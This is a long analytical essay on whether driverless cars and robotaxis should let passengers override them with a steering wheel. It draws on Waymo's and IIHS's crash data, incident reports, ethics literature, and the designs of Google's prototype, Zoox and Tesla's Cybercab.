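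Opponents of steering wheels fear this reliance on a human backup. But the car was a prototype with known weaknesses, and removing its steering wheel would not have fixed any of them. After the crash, Uber let the system brake as hard as its limits permitted, even when braking couldn't prevent a collision, and made Volvo's safety features available during automated driving.

The NTSB called the driver's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that usually works. It named her failure to monitor the car as the probable cause and Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green disputes this division of blame, arguing that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble. Either way, training and written rules weren't enough to keep a bored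 driver watching the road.

### Crashes that Waymo's test drivers prevented

The best evidence that override can prevent crashes comes from Waymo, which gave up on relying on drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that the company's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with trained test drivers, and 65,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. The roads had speed limits of up to 45 mph.

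Whenever a test driver took control, Waymo simulated what would have happened otherwise. It ran the car's software from that time, starting from the car's actual position and speed, to predict the car's path. It then checked whether this path overlapped with the recorded path of anyone else. If it did, Waymo used a model of human reactions to estimate whether the other person would have braked or swerved in time. It counted a contact only if the two still collided in the simulation.

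There were 20 real contacts, and the simulations produced 27 more that the test drivers had prevented. In two of the real contacts, the driver's intervention had made the collision milder, so Schwall and colleagues counted these as simulated contacts, at their simulated severity, giving final figures of 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

| Severity | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| No injury expected | 14 | 16 |
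| Some chance of injury, but no airbag deployment | 1 | 8 |
| Airbag deployment, actual or expected, in any vehicle | 3 | 5 |
| Severe or life-threatening injury expected | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

One of the real contacts happened with nobody in the driver's seat, when another car hit the Waymo vehicle from behind. That leaves 46 contacts that would have happened during the supervised miles if nobody had intervened. The test drivers prevented 27 of them, or 59%. They did at least as well in the more serious cases. Of the seven contacts that would have been severe enough to set off an airbag, five happened only in simulation.

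One of those five shows why a person might need a steering wheel and not just a stop button. Late at night, a car came towards the Waymo vehicle on the wrong side of the road, and the test driver took control, presumably to move out of the way. In the simulation, the automated driving system braked to a complete stop in its lane, and the other car hit it at 29 mph. A passenger who could only stop the car would also have been hit.

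In all eight of the most serious cases, actual and simulated, another road user made an error, such as running a red light or turning across the Waymo vehicle's path. The test drivers in these cases were more often responding to other people's driving than correcting a car that had misunderstood its surroundings, which is the situation people who argue for override often imagine.

Test drivers very rarely had an opportunity to prevent a contact. Schwall and colleagues note that 6.1 million miles is more than 500 years of driving for an average American. At that yearly mileage, a person supervising one of these cars would prevent a contact of any kind about once every 19 years, and one serious enough to set off an airbag about once a century. More than 99.9% of the test drivers' interventions were not needed to prevent a contact, although most of them had nothing to do with safety. An owner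 is unlikely to stay alert for years to prevent a single contact that may be minor.

Waymo also chose test drivers with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect these drivers to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers, and warn against using their performance to predict anyone else's. According to Automotive Fleet, an earlier Google report put its test drivers' average response time to takeover alerts at 0.84 seconds, much faster than that of distracted drivers in simulator studies.

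The simulations could overcount or undercount contacts. Waymo's model gave each road user one fixed reaction, but a real person might have swerved sooner or been looking at a phone. The paper also doesn't identify any real contacts that happened because a test driver intervened, so these can't be subtracted from the 27 that the simulations suggest drivers prevented. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the number of simulated contacts, since each one makes the company's system look worse.

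The figures are for 2019 software. As the software improves, a person can prevent fewer crashes but has just as many chances to interfere when the car is driving correctly.

### 271 million miles with no human driver

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its own analysis, Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is a reduction of 82%, or 841 injury crashes. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

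The count covers every crash in which anyone was hurt, whether or not they were in the Waymo vehicle and whoever was at fault. Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, and the human rate from police records. It then raises the human rate to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about, and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of a city where its taxis drive most.

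Without the first adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo's injury rate could also be lower partly because its taxis sometimes travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. But airbags in these cars deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes was just as large.

The IIHS study provides an outside check. Its researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that weren't real crashes, then judged which of the rest a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They calculated crash rates only for Waymo, because no other company had published its mileage.

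| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| All crashes serious enough to report to police | Not among its main measures | 68% fewer |

The agreement on injuries is reassuring, but the overall results varied widely between cities. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It relied on Waymo for the mileage. IIHS also has some connection to the company, whose safety page quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners". Still, IIHS criticised the federal reporting system, which it considers inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.

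Both comparisons are with human drivers as a whole, including those who are drunk, tired or texting. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat, and Waymo acknowledges that it lacks the mileage data to make that comparison. It also hasn't driven far enough to draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also have reservations because the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

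Waymo's record is useful for the argument about steering wheels mainly because nobody on board could legitimately take over. It shows that a car can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers without help from its passengers, although Waymo's cars still use remote assistance.

We can't tell from the crash record whether letting passengers override the cars would make them safer still, but we can put an upper limit on the benefit. Even if passengers prevented every injury crash and caused none, that would be 0.67 fewer per million miles. A good share of those crashes look hard for a passenger to prevent, because a passenger can do little about being hit from behind. Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes were rear-end collisions, and in the earlier Phoenix data, the Waymo vehicle was the one in front in 15 of 16 such contacts, actual and simulated.

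### Mistakes that cause no crash

Waymo's 82% figure covers surface streets but not freeways, where the company says it has driven too few miles for a statistical comparison. The figure therefore wouldn't reflect an incident in which a driverless car tried to enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction while police cars held back traffic.

Supporters of override have this kind of failure in mind. A passenger looking out of the window might well understand what a line of police cars meant, and with working controls could slow down or stay behind them, but a passenger who was reading would be no help. Even an attentive passenger might struggle to find a safe way out of the construction zone once the car was inside it.

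If the car hit nothing and nobody was hurt, the incident would not count toward the company's crash rate, even in a comparison that included freeways. Counting crashes can therefore miss mistakes that a person on board could have corrected, just as it misses cases where an owner steers a Tesla back into its lane.

### Why the records don't settle the question

The three arrangements differ in much more than who can reach the steering wheel.

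| Arrangement | People | Cars and roads | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner supervising | Ordinary drivers, some distracted | Level 2 cars, in these cases on freeways and highways | Individual crashes, with no mileage for comparison |
| Test driver supervising | Waymo's trained and monitored staff | Waymo's 2019 system, on Phoenix roads of up to 45 mph | Actual and simulated contacts over 6.1 million miles |
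| No driver | Passengers who may not intervene | Waymo's newer systems, on surface streets in five cities | Injury crashes over 271.3 million miles |

The Tesla in the Mountain View crash needed a person to correct it, and Waymo's cars are much more capable, so comparing that crash with Waymo's 82% doesn't show that steering wheels make cars dangerous. The 27 prevented contacts are also not an estimate of how many crashes passengers would prevent today, because passengers are not trained test drivers and the software has changed.

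A fair test would use the same cars on the same roads and let passengers override a randomly chosen half of them. Nobody appears to have done this. The IIHS data come fairly close, since 64 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened in driverless operation and the other 25 under human supervision. But IIHS had mileage only for the driverless cars, so it couldn't calculate a crash rate for the supervised ones, and the supervisors were not ordinary passengers.

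A proper trial would also have to be very large. If letting passengers override the car reduced injury crashes by a fifth, a trial at Waymo's current crash rate would need about 530 million miles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two groups together would need nearly four times the distance that Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting near misses or simulating each override, as Waymo did with its test drivers, but they would then depend on a model of what the car and everyone around it would have done.

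## Should a person be able to override a car that has not asked?

There has been no trial of passenger override, so the arguments rest on individual incidents, the record of test drivers and some arithmetic. An override is harder than a takeover in one respect, because the person has to notice a danger without any warning, decide that the car has missed it, and act.

### A car that doesn't know it is failing

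If a car mistakes a flooded underpass for a wet road, nothing prompts it to slow down or issue a takeover request. Misread surroundings were the most common technical worry in Rezaei and Caulfield's survey. A second observer is useful only if the two don't fail in the same situations, and a person on board usually makes different mistakes from the car.

People are also better at recognising bad intentions. *拦车抢劫还能这么干* (智行汽车, 2026), a report by a Chinese motoring outlet, relays a passenger's account of a robbery in a Waymo taxi in San Francisco. A gang stopped the car and smashed both front windows, and the passenger reported being punched three times. The report says the car treated the robbers as ordinary pedestrians and did not move, whereas a human driver might have tried to get away.

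This is one person's story, and override might not have improved the outcome. Getting away could have meant driving at people, and the robbers could have used the controls too. Waymo's passenger safety plan lets riders sound the horn from a screen, dial 911 from the app or contact support staff, but none of these moves the car. Support staff typically answer within 60 seconds, which is a long wait during a robbery.

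### Interventions that make things worse

In October 2018, a Waymo car was driving itself at about 21 mph along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get around a truck. The test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" (Waymo's collision report, 2018) and moved into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist had just entered that lane to pass. Waymo's *the very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) explains that the driver had not seen the motorcycle. The car's rear bumper struck the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

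Digital Trends reports that John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive, said the car "would have avoided the collision by taking a safer course of action" if the driver had not taken over. It had been tracking both the motorcycle and the merging car. Krafcik's claim relies on Waymo's own simulation, and the company had an interest in the result, but the claim is plausible for a car with sensors facing in every direction.

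A car really was moving into the test driver's lane, but he was wrong to think that the system needed his help. A person inside can see a hazard before seeing the car respond to it, so even someone who reads the road correctly may intervene needlessly.

Times Higher Education's *Kant is my co-driver* points out that many people want an override for when a crash is imminent, which is "exactly when human beings do worst". Martin Steinert, a professor at the Norwegian university NTNU, agrees. In Science Norway's *Safer with or without a steering wheel in autonomous vehicles?*, he calls the idea of suddenly taking control of a car that is about to spin "absurd", and cites a student-built car at Stanford that could already hold a drift in tight circles on loose gravel in 2008. This is a good argument about skids, where the computer's speed matters most. It is weaker when the car misunderstands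 its surroundings, because those failures can take much longer to unfold. For example, a passenger may have ten seconds to notice that the car is heading for floodwater.

People have also overridden automation that was working properly. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off pumps that the safety system had started. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. A passenger has the advantage of windows but, like the operators, can't see everything the automation is responding to.

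A car might prevent needless interventions by showing passengers what it has detected. In 2014 and 2015, Steinert and colleagues built a prototype with a strip of lights along the dashboard that glowed on the side where the car had detected an obstacle. Its footplate also rose slightly, the way a driver's foot lifts towards the brake. A passenger who notices a pedestrian has less reason to grab the wheel if a light comes on for that pedestrian, and more reason if none does. The builders wanted to win passengers' confidence, so the prototype is only a hint of how a car might prevent interventions.

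Override can also leave people unsure who is driving. Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled back on the controls while another pushed forward. Neither knew what the other was doing, because the controls gave no physical feedback and didn't indicate who was in command. All 228 people on board died. Similar confusion could arise between a passenger and a car. A passenger might turn the wheel and think they have taken over when the system has treated the movement as an accidental bump and ignored it. Or they might let go, thinking the system has resumed driving when it hasn't, which would leave nobody in control.

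### Who might be in the car

Pilots and test drivers are trained, and their employers expect them to be awake and sober. Taxi passengers may be untrained, asleep or drunk. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man who fell asleep on his way home from a birthday party in Los Angeles and woke when firefighters opened the door to ask if he was all right. A sleeping passenger can't correct the car's mistakes. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, expect that people with reliable driverless cars will also ride drunk and send their children to school alone. Waymo already carries blind passengers and, in California, children accompanied by an adult.

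Working controls would give passengers a way to cause a crash. A child could pull at the wheel, or a sleeper could slump against it. Designers could reduce accidental overrides by requiring a firm grip or a long press, but this would also delay a passenger who needed to take over to prevent a crash.

No such check would stop someone who means to take the car. Landymore (2026), in *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle*, reports that Waymo called the police after noticing two passengers handling an assault rifle in one of its taxis. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo Robotaxi Drives Law-Breaking Riders Straight To Police*, reports that another Waymo car took two teenagers to a California police department. Neither case is about passengers using the controls, but with a working steering wheel they could have tried to drive away. Under Waymo's plan, staff who see apparently criminal behaviour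 end the trip, so that the car pulls over, and call 911. Override would let the passenger cancel the decision to end the trip.

Waymo tells riders not to touch the steering wheel. According to InsideEVs' *'Resisting The Urge'*, the controls don't work while the car drives itself, and if the system detects interference, it should stop the car safely and alert support staff. If so, Waymo's experience can show how often passengers reach for the wheel, but not how well they would drive if they took over.

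### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the tradeoff between a rider's rescues and a rider's mistakes. In the example, each dangerous error by the car leads to a crash unless the rider prevents it.

| Per million miles | Number |
|---|---|
| Dangerous errors by the car | 1 |
| Errors the rider notices (half) | 0.5 |
| Crashes the rider prevents (half of those noticed) | 0.25 |
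| Needless interventions by the rider | 10 |
| Crashes the rider causes (1 in 20 needless interventions) | 0.5 |
| Net change in crashes | +0.25 |

Without override, this car has 1 crash per million miles. With override, it has 1.25, even though the rider prevents a quarter of the crashes it would otherwise have had.

Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors, *n* the share the rider notices and *r* the share of those the rider rescues. Let *N* be the number of needless interventions and *c* the chance that each one causes a crash. Override reduces crashes when

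*e* × *n* × *r* > *N* × *c*.

The break-even number of needless interventions is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5 per million miles. If the car becomes ten times safer, the rider can prevent only 0.025 crashes, and the break-even number falls to 0.5. Riders won't necessarily make fewer needless interventions as cars improve, so an override that helps in an early model could cause more crashes than it prevents in a later one.

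Changing one number at a time shows what would reverse the result.

| Change | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Car ten times safer | 0.025 | 0.5 | +0.475 |
| Car ten times more dangerous | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 |
| Rider rarely wrong (1 needless intervention) | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Gentler interventions (1 in 100 causes a crash) | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.15 |

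A rider who is rarely wrong makes the original car safer, but in the car that is ten times safer, even this rider causes more crashes (0.05) than they prevent (0.025).

The example also treats all crashes as equally bad. If the crashes that riders prevented were more than twice as harmful as the ones they caused, override would reduce harm even with the original numbers. This could be true of riders who only brake. In the 2019 test-driving data from Schwall and colleagues, 11 of the 13 real rear-end contacts were so mild that no injury was expected. Swerving can do more harm, as it did to the motorcyclist in Mountain View.

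If an average ride is five miles long, ten needless interventions amount to one in 20,000 rides. Break-even in the safer car would be one in 400,000. I doubt needless interventions would be that rare. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) reports that some riders have experienced sudden stops, wrong turns and crashes, and a wrong turn might tempt someone to grab the wheel when there is no danger.

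On the other hand, 1 in 20 may be far too pessimistic. Waymo's test drivers prevented 27 contacts in less than 0.1% of their interventions, so they must have intervened more than 27,000 times. Even if interventions caused all 19 actual contacts that the cars had under supervision, less than 1 in 1,400 interventions caused a contact. At 1 in 1,400, the example would break even at 350 needless interventions per million miles instead of 5.

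However, most of those interventions were routine, and trained staff carried them out. A startled passenger would surely do worse, but nobody has measured how much worse, and whether allowing overrides does more good than harm depends on that.

### Duty and blame

Letting people intervene raises the question of whether they should be required to. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a duty to watch the road and intervene is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents. If self-driving cars cut accidents by 15% and attentive users would cut deaths by another 15%, people would seem to have a moral obligation to pay attention, limited to dangers they could reasonably foresee and react to in time.

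Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that this would remain true as the cars improved. Between 2005 and 2009, cars in Germany had about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres, which is about 75 years of driving for an average American. A self-driving car ought to have accidents even less often. They find it implausible that someone with nothing else to do could stay alert for such a rare event. They also expect that, as the cars become more sophisticated, overrides might cause more accidents than they prevent, which is what happens in the example above.

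Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to blaming people for accidents they couldn't have prevented. When the state holds a passenger responsible for a death because of inattention, it tells the public that the passenger could have prevented it. If people typically can't react in time, this is false, and they call it a form of defamation. They would instead make users share the cost of accidents, without blaming them, through a tax or compulsory insurance, since everyone who uses such a car takes a similar risk. That scheme would work equally well for cars without a steering wheel.

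Elish examines how people assign blame in practice. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. After the Air France crash, US news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block the airspeed sensors on this model and had begun replacing them, but one typical report did not mention this until its second half.

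Elish also discusses the Uber crash in Tempe. The local police chief said early on that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the test driver were possible. Two months later, the NTSB's preliminary report described failures in the software. The early blame was one-sided, but the case doesn't fit the concept perfectly, because the driver was watching television and had more control over the outcome than the concept assumes. An untrained passenger whom the company has told to relax would be a much clearer example.

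A steering wheel may therefore make its user easier to blame. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* contrasts two crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when one of its self-driving cars collided with a bus. After a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla stressed that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility". The companies' positions were not equivalent, because Tesla's system needed a supervising driver. Stanton (2015), in *Driverless cars are a catch 22*, fears that people will do none of the driving but take all of the responsibility.

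This risk is a reason to change the rules about blame, but not necessarily to remove the wheel. Passengers on many trains can pull an emergency handle, and nobody normally blames them for an accident if they didn't pull it. The law could treat an override the same way, as something a passenger may use but has no duty to use.

### Would a safer machine end the right to drive?

Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for other people on the road, they think human driving should be illegal. People may be entitled to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker claim to endanger others who haven't agreed to it. Sparrow and Howard compare someone who takes the wheel from a safer machine to a drunk driver, and they expect that a car offering manual control would eventually count as a defective product.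 In *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, Bhargava and Berkey (2016) also compare human driving to drunk driving, and argue that the reasons for compulsory vaccination would support making people use automated cars.

Their argument is stronger against driving whole trips by hand than against override. They compare a human driver with a machine, whereas override adds a few seconds of human driving to a trip the machine otherwise drives. A worse driver can still help a better one. A passenger who can barely drive may prevent a crash by shouting "stop" to an expert who hasn't seen a child step into the road. The value of override depends on whether people intervene mostly when the machine is wrong. Override could therefore be worth keeping even after machines drive better than people, or worth removing sooner if people used it badly enough.

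Defenders of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons, reply instead that people must remain in control of what machines do and answerable for it, and that a better safety record doesn't guarantee either. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for such control in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for it.

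These conditions don't require a steering wheel. Engineers and operating staff could meet both from elsewhere, and a passenger who grabs the wheel without understanding the system doesn't increase meaningful human control. The idea of meaningful human control better supports a simpler demand, that people should be able to make a car stop and let them out even if it is driving safely, and a button is enough for that.

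### Between full override and none

Riders can press Waymo's **pull-over button** on the screen inside the car or in the app. The car confirms the request with a sound and a message and looks for a safe place to stop, taking account of parking laws, nearby traffic and available kerb space. The rider can cancel the request.

A needless press does little harm, because the system keeps driving and chooses where to stop, so *c* in the illustration is close to zero. But the button also protects fewer people than a steering wheel might. The car needs time to find a place to stop, and if it has misread the road ahead, it may choose an unsafe one. The button is best for a passenger who feels ill, or whose car is behaving oddly but isn't about to hit anything.

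Passengers who want to get out can also make the car stop by opening the door. In one crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo car detected an open door and began to slow down in its lane. A passenger stepped out before it had stopped, and a rear tyre came to rest on their foot. The car stayed there until emergency workers lifted it. In a similar incident recorded by NHTSA, a tyre touched a passenger who fell while getting out. Whatever these passengers' reasons, a pull-over button helps only if people use it and wait for the car to stop.

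With a **request the car may refuse**, the passenger can ask the car to brake or steer, and the car first checks that doing so is safe. Similarly, in normal operation, the flight computer on an Airbus plane overrides any pilot command that would make the plane stall. On Flight 447, however, the loss of airspeed readings switched this protection off, and the pilots stalled the plane.

A car that can refuse requests would have a related weakness, because it would check them against the same picture of the road that may be wrong. If it mistakes the floodwater for a wet road, it may refuse a request to leave its lane. A designer could let the car accept requests to slow down more readily than requests to steer, since slowing down is usually less risky.

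In the illustration, a car that accepts a share *g* of the useful interventions and a share *f* of the harmful ones prevents 0.25*g* crashes and causes 0.5*f*. As a rough test, the filter makes override worthwhile when *g* is more than twice *f*. For example, a car that accepted 60% of the useful interventions and 20% of the harmful ones would prevent 0.15 crashes and cause 0.10.

A **steering wheel that works only when the car has stopped** prevents people from intervening at speed, whether that would help or do harm. It might have let someone roll the car off the trapped foot, or let the robbery victim drive away. It might also have let the robbers drive away, and a drunk passenger could use it to start a trip. Waymo limits this risk by having its staff decide who may drive, and they can authorise police officers to switch a car to manual mode.

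| Design | Where it helps most | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pull-over button | The passenger wants to get out and there is time to stop | Stopping takes too long, or isn't the right response |
| Request the car may refuse | The car can check the request against a correct view of the road | The car refuses because it has misread the road |
| Wheel that works only when stopped | The car is stuck or trapped | A thief or a drunk passenger drives away |
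| Full override | The passenger notices an error in time to steer or brake | The passenger intervenes needlessly or maliciously at speed |

The choice also depends on who owns the car. A taxi company knows little about its passengers' driving, so a pull-over button is safer unless the company can show that passengers intervene well. The owner of a private Level 4 car needs working controls anyway, for roads where the system doesn't work, and is usually a licensed driver who knows the car. Full override is easier to defend in a private car, although the owner may be asleep or a child may be in the driver's seat.

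## Cars built without a steering wheel, and who moves them when they stop

A taxi company that will never let its passengers drive can leave out the steering wheel. Google did so in a 2014 prototype, and Zoox did so in its robotaxi. Since September 3, 2026, Tesla has been carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel. Without a wheel, a company needs another way to do everything a person could have done with it, including driving the car away after it has stopped.

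### What has to replace the steering wheel

In most ordinary cars, a shaft connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and brake fluid carries the force of the driver's foot to the brakes. If the motor that assists the steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort. A driverless car has nobody to do this, so it needs a second way to steer and brake.

The backup must also be separate from the main system. As an invented example, suppose a steering motor fails once in 100,000 hours. Two motors that failed independently would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of failures came from something the motors shared, such as a power cable, the car would lose both about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often. This is why engineers duplicate power supplies and computers as well as motors.

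The backup only has to get the car to a minimal risk condition. According to Tesla's plan for emergency workers, quoted in The Autopian's *The First Responder’s Guide To The Tesla Cybercab Was Released*, a Cybercab with a connection or hardware problem flashes its hazard lights rapidly and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. After a crash, it should stop, park, unlock its doors and open a voice line to Tesla's support staff.

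A Waymo taxi has a steering wheel, but it also needs backup brakes and a way to stop safely because nobody is in the driver's seat. Removing the wheel as well means that a police officer can't get in and drive the car away in the usual manner if it stops and can't start again by itself.

### Help from a distance

In many stops, the car still works but its software can't determine what to do next, and remote assistance is often enough to get it going. Zoox's assistants, for example, can suggest a path around an obstruction. A short delay in the data link does little harm because the car drives the path itself.

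Delay matters more in remote driving. If the video and the commands together add half a second of delay, a car at about 67 mph travels 15 metres before it responds, while a car at 5 mph travels about one metre. Remote driving is therefore much easier to defend for a car creeping out of an intersection than for one in freeway traffic.

Remote staff also make mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus because a remote assistant had wrongly told it that it could, according to a preliminary NTSB report described by The Texas Tribune (2026). Many cars may also need help at once. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited in the road for an answer. A steering wheel is a real advantage in a citywide emergency because one person can drive a stopped car away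 without waiting for other cars to be helped first.

### Google's prototype and the cars that followed it

Google's prototype was a small electric two-seater with a button to start the trip and another to stop the car. Its top speed of 25 mph made a safe stop far easier. A car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with 106 metres from 65 mph.

Google planned to build its prototypes without manual controls but fitted temporary ones for testing because California's rules required them at the time. In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind and couldn't have used manual controls anyway, rode alone through Austin in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals.

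Waymo retired the prototype in 2017 and concentrated on Chrysler minivans. It said mass-produced vehicles would bring the technology to more people sooner, could travel at full speed and had the comforts passengers expect. None of these reasons involved passengers taking over the driving. The minivans and the later Jaguars came with steering wheels because carmakers already built those models for human drivers. Keeping the wheels also meant Waymo didn't have to redesign the cars.

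### Zoox

Zoox, which Amazon owns, departed further from conventional car design. Its robotaxi has two pairs of seats facing each other and drives equally well in either direction, so it has no fixed front where a driver could sit. It also steers with all four wheels. In September 2025, Zoox began offering the public free rides in Las Vegas.

Zoox's design fits four passengers into a vehicle about 12 feet long and lets it leave a dead end without turning around. A steering wheel would remove much of this benefit, because it would take up one of the four seats and make one end the front. But without one, nobody can drive the vehicle in the ordinary way to a depot or out of an area its software doesn't know. Zoox also needed a different vehicle for much of its testing, so it used Toyota SUVs with ordinary controls and a test driver.

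### The Cybercab

The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that dozens of Cybercabs went onto Austin's streets at the launch, with no way for passengers to take control in an emergency. Federal regulators have opened an audit of Tesla's certification of the car (Condon, 2026, *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch*).

Both of the Cybercab's seats face forward, so removing the steering wheel frees less room than it does in Zoox's vehicle. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) lists 43.4 inches of leg room and a 20.2-cubic-foot trunk. Passengers can't do much with the space where a wheel would be, because they must keep their feet flat on the floor and recline the seat less than 35 degrees. A seat belt protects people properly only if they sit upright. The trunk is large more because the car has two seats and a front-mounted motor than because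 it has no wheel.

Tesla also builds some Cybercabs with a steering wheel and pedals for testing. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026) lists how they differ from the version without controls. They have extra cabling and a supporting structure for the steering column, the left front airbag is inside the wheel, and a child safety seat doesn't fit on that side. The last difference has little practical effect so far, because Tesla doesn't allow children under 13 in the car.

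The cost saving is harder to establish. Knutsson's *Tesla builds a car with no steering wheel. Now what?* gives a reported price of under $30,000, but a two-seat car with a battery of roughly 48 kWh, the size EVwire reports, would be fairly cheap even with a steering wheel. Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, has said the car can have a wheel and pedals if it must, according to TechSpot's *Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals*. That suggests adding a wheel is not prohibitively expensive, though she gave no figure.

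Passengers can't steer a Cybercab into anything, but they can still interfere with the trip in several ways:

| What the passenger does | What the car should do |
|---|---|
| Touches "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app | Stops at the side of the road as soon as it safely can, which may take longer on a highway |
| Presses the STOP button between the ceiling lights | Starts to pull over immediately, ends the ride and connects the passenger to support |
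| Pulls the door lever fully upwards | Ends the trip and stops in its lane, or may pull over instead at high speed |
| Unbuckles a seat belt | Stops driving itself and parks |

Tesla warns riders that ending a trip improperly can cause an accident and even death. A frightened passenger who pulls the door lever could leave the car stopped in a traffic lane, so removing the steering wheel has reduced the harm a passenger can do but not eliminated it.

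| Design | Main gains | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Google's prototype | Simple controls; open to people who can't drive | Speeds above 25 mph; an easy way for staff to drive it |
| Zoox | Four facing seats in a short vehicle; travels in either direction | Ordinary driving by staff or police |
| Cybercab | A clear left-hand seat; less hardware; no steering by passengers | Ordinary driving by staff or police; a passenger's chance to steer away from danger |

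### How to move a stopped Cybercab

Texas requires commercial operators of automated vehicles to file a plan for emergency workers with the state's Department of Public Safety, as TxDMV's *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026) explains. Pearl (2026), in *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs*, quotes from the Cybercab plan. Together with Tesla's more detailed emergency guide, it gives roughly this order of steps:

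| Step | What happens | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Call Tesla | The officer or firefighter phones a 24-hour line or speaks through the car's outside speakers | Someone answering |
| 2. Remote movement | Tesla's staff move the car | A data link and a car that can still drive |
| 3. Touchscreen | Tesla checks the person's identity and unlocks the controls in the car | The link, battery power and a working screen |
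| 4. Pushing | People push the car a very short distance in Neutral | Battery power and little risk of fire or electric shock |
| 5. Towing | A truck winches the car up and carries it away | A suitable truck |

Before working on the car, responders have to make sure it won't drive off. A stationary Cybercab may still be in automated mode, so Tesla tells responders to ask its staff to immobilise the car. It also tells them to "cage" the car with obstacles its cameras can see and to chock the wheels. Keeping a door open also stops the car from driving itself. If nobody at Tesla answers, responders should put the obstacles in place before touching anything.

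To use the touchscreen, the responder must be in uniform and hold a badge or other official identification up to a camera on the pillar behind the door. A Tesla employee then grants access, according to the plan quoted in SchwarzTech's *Don't Get in a Crash in a Cybercab*. The controls include a virtual joystick. According to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, the user apparently swipes up and down to go forwards and backwards, and sideways to turn, with separate buttons for stopping and sounding the horn.

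Two riders found this screen open when they got into their Cybercabs in the first days of service. The screen should not have been visible, but neither rider could make the car move, so the lock on the controls seems to have worked. Without the lock, passengers would have been able to steer from the screen, which is a worse control than a wheel.

One person can keep a 1,412 kg Cybercab rolling on level ground, which takes roughly 140 newtons of force. Pushing it up a 3% slope takes about 550 newtons and needs several people. The car applies its parking brake if it rolls faster than 5 mph. At that speed it covers 20 metres in nine seconds, which is quick enough to clear an intersection once everyone is in position.

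According to Pearl, the way to steer the car while pushing it is to turn the front wheels by hand. But Tesla's emergency guide gives that instruction as part of towing, where a person turns the front tyres, if necessary, to line the car up while a winch pulls it onto the truck. Responders could perhaps also angle the wheels before pushing the car, but they would have to stop and turn them again whenever it needed to change direction.

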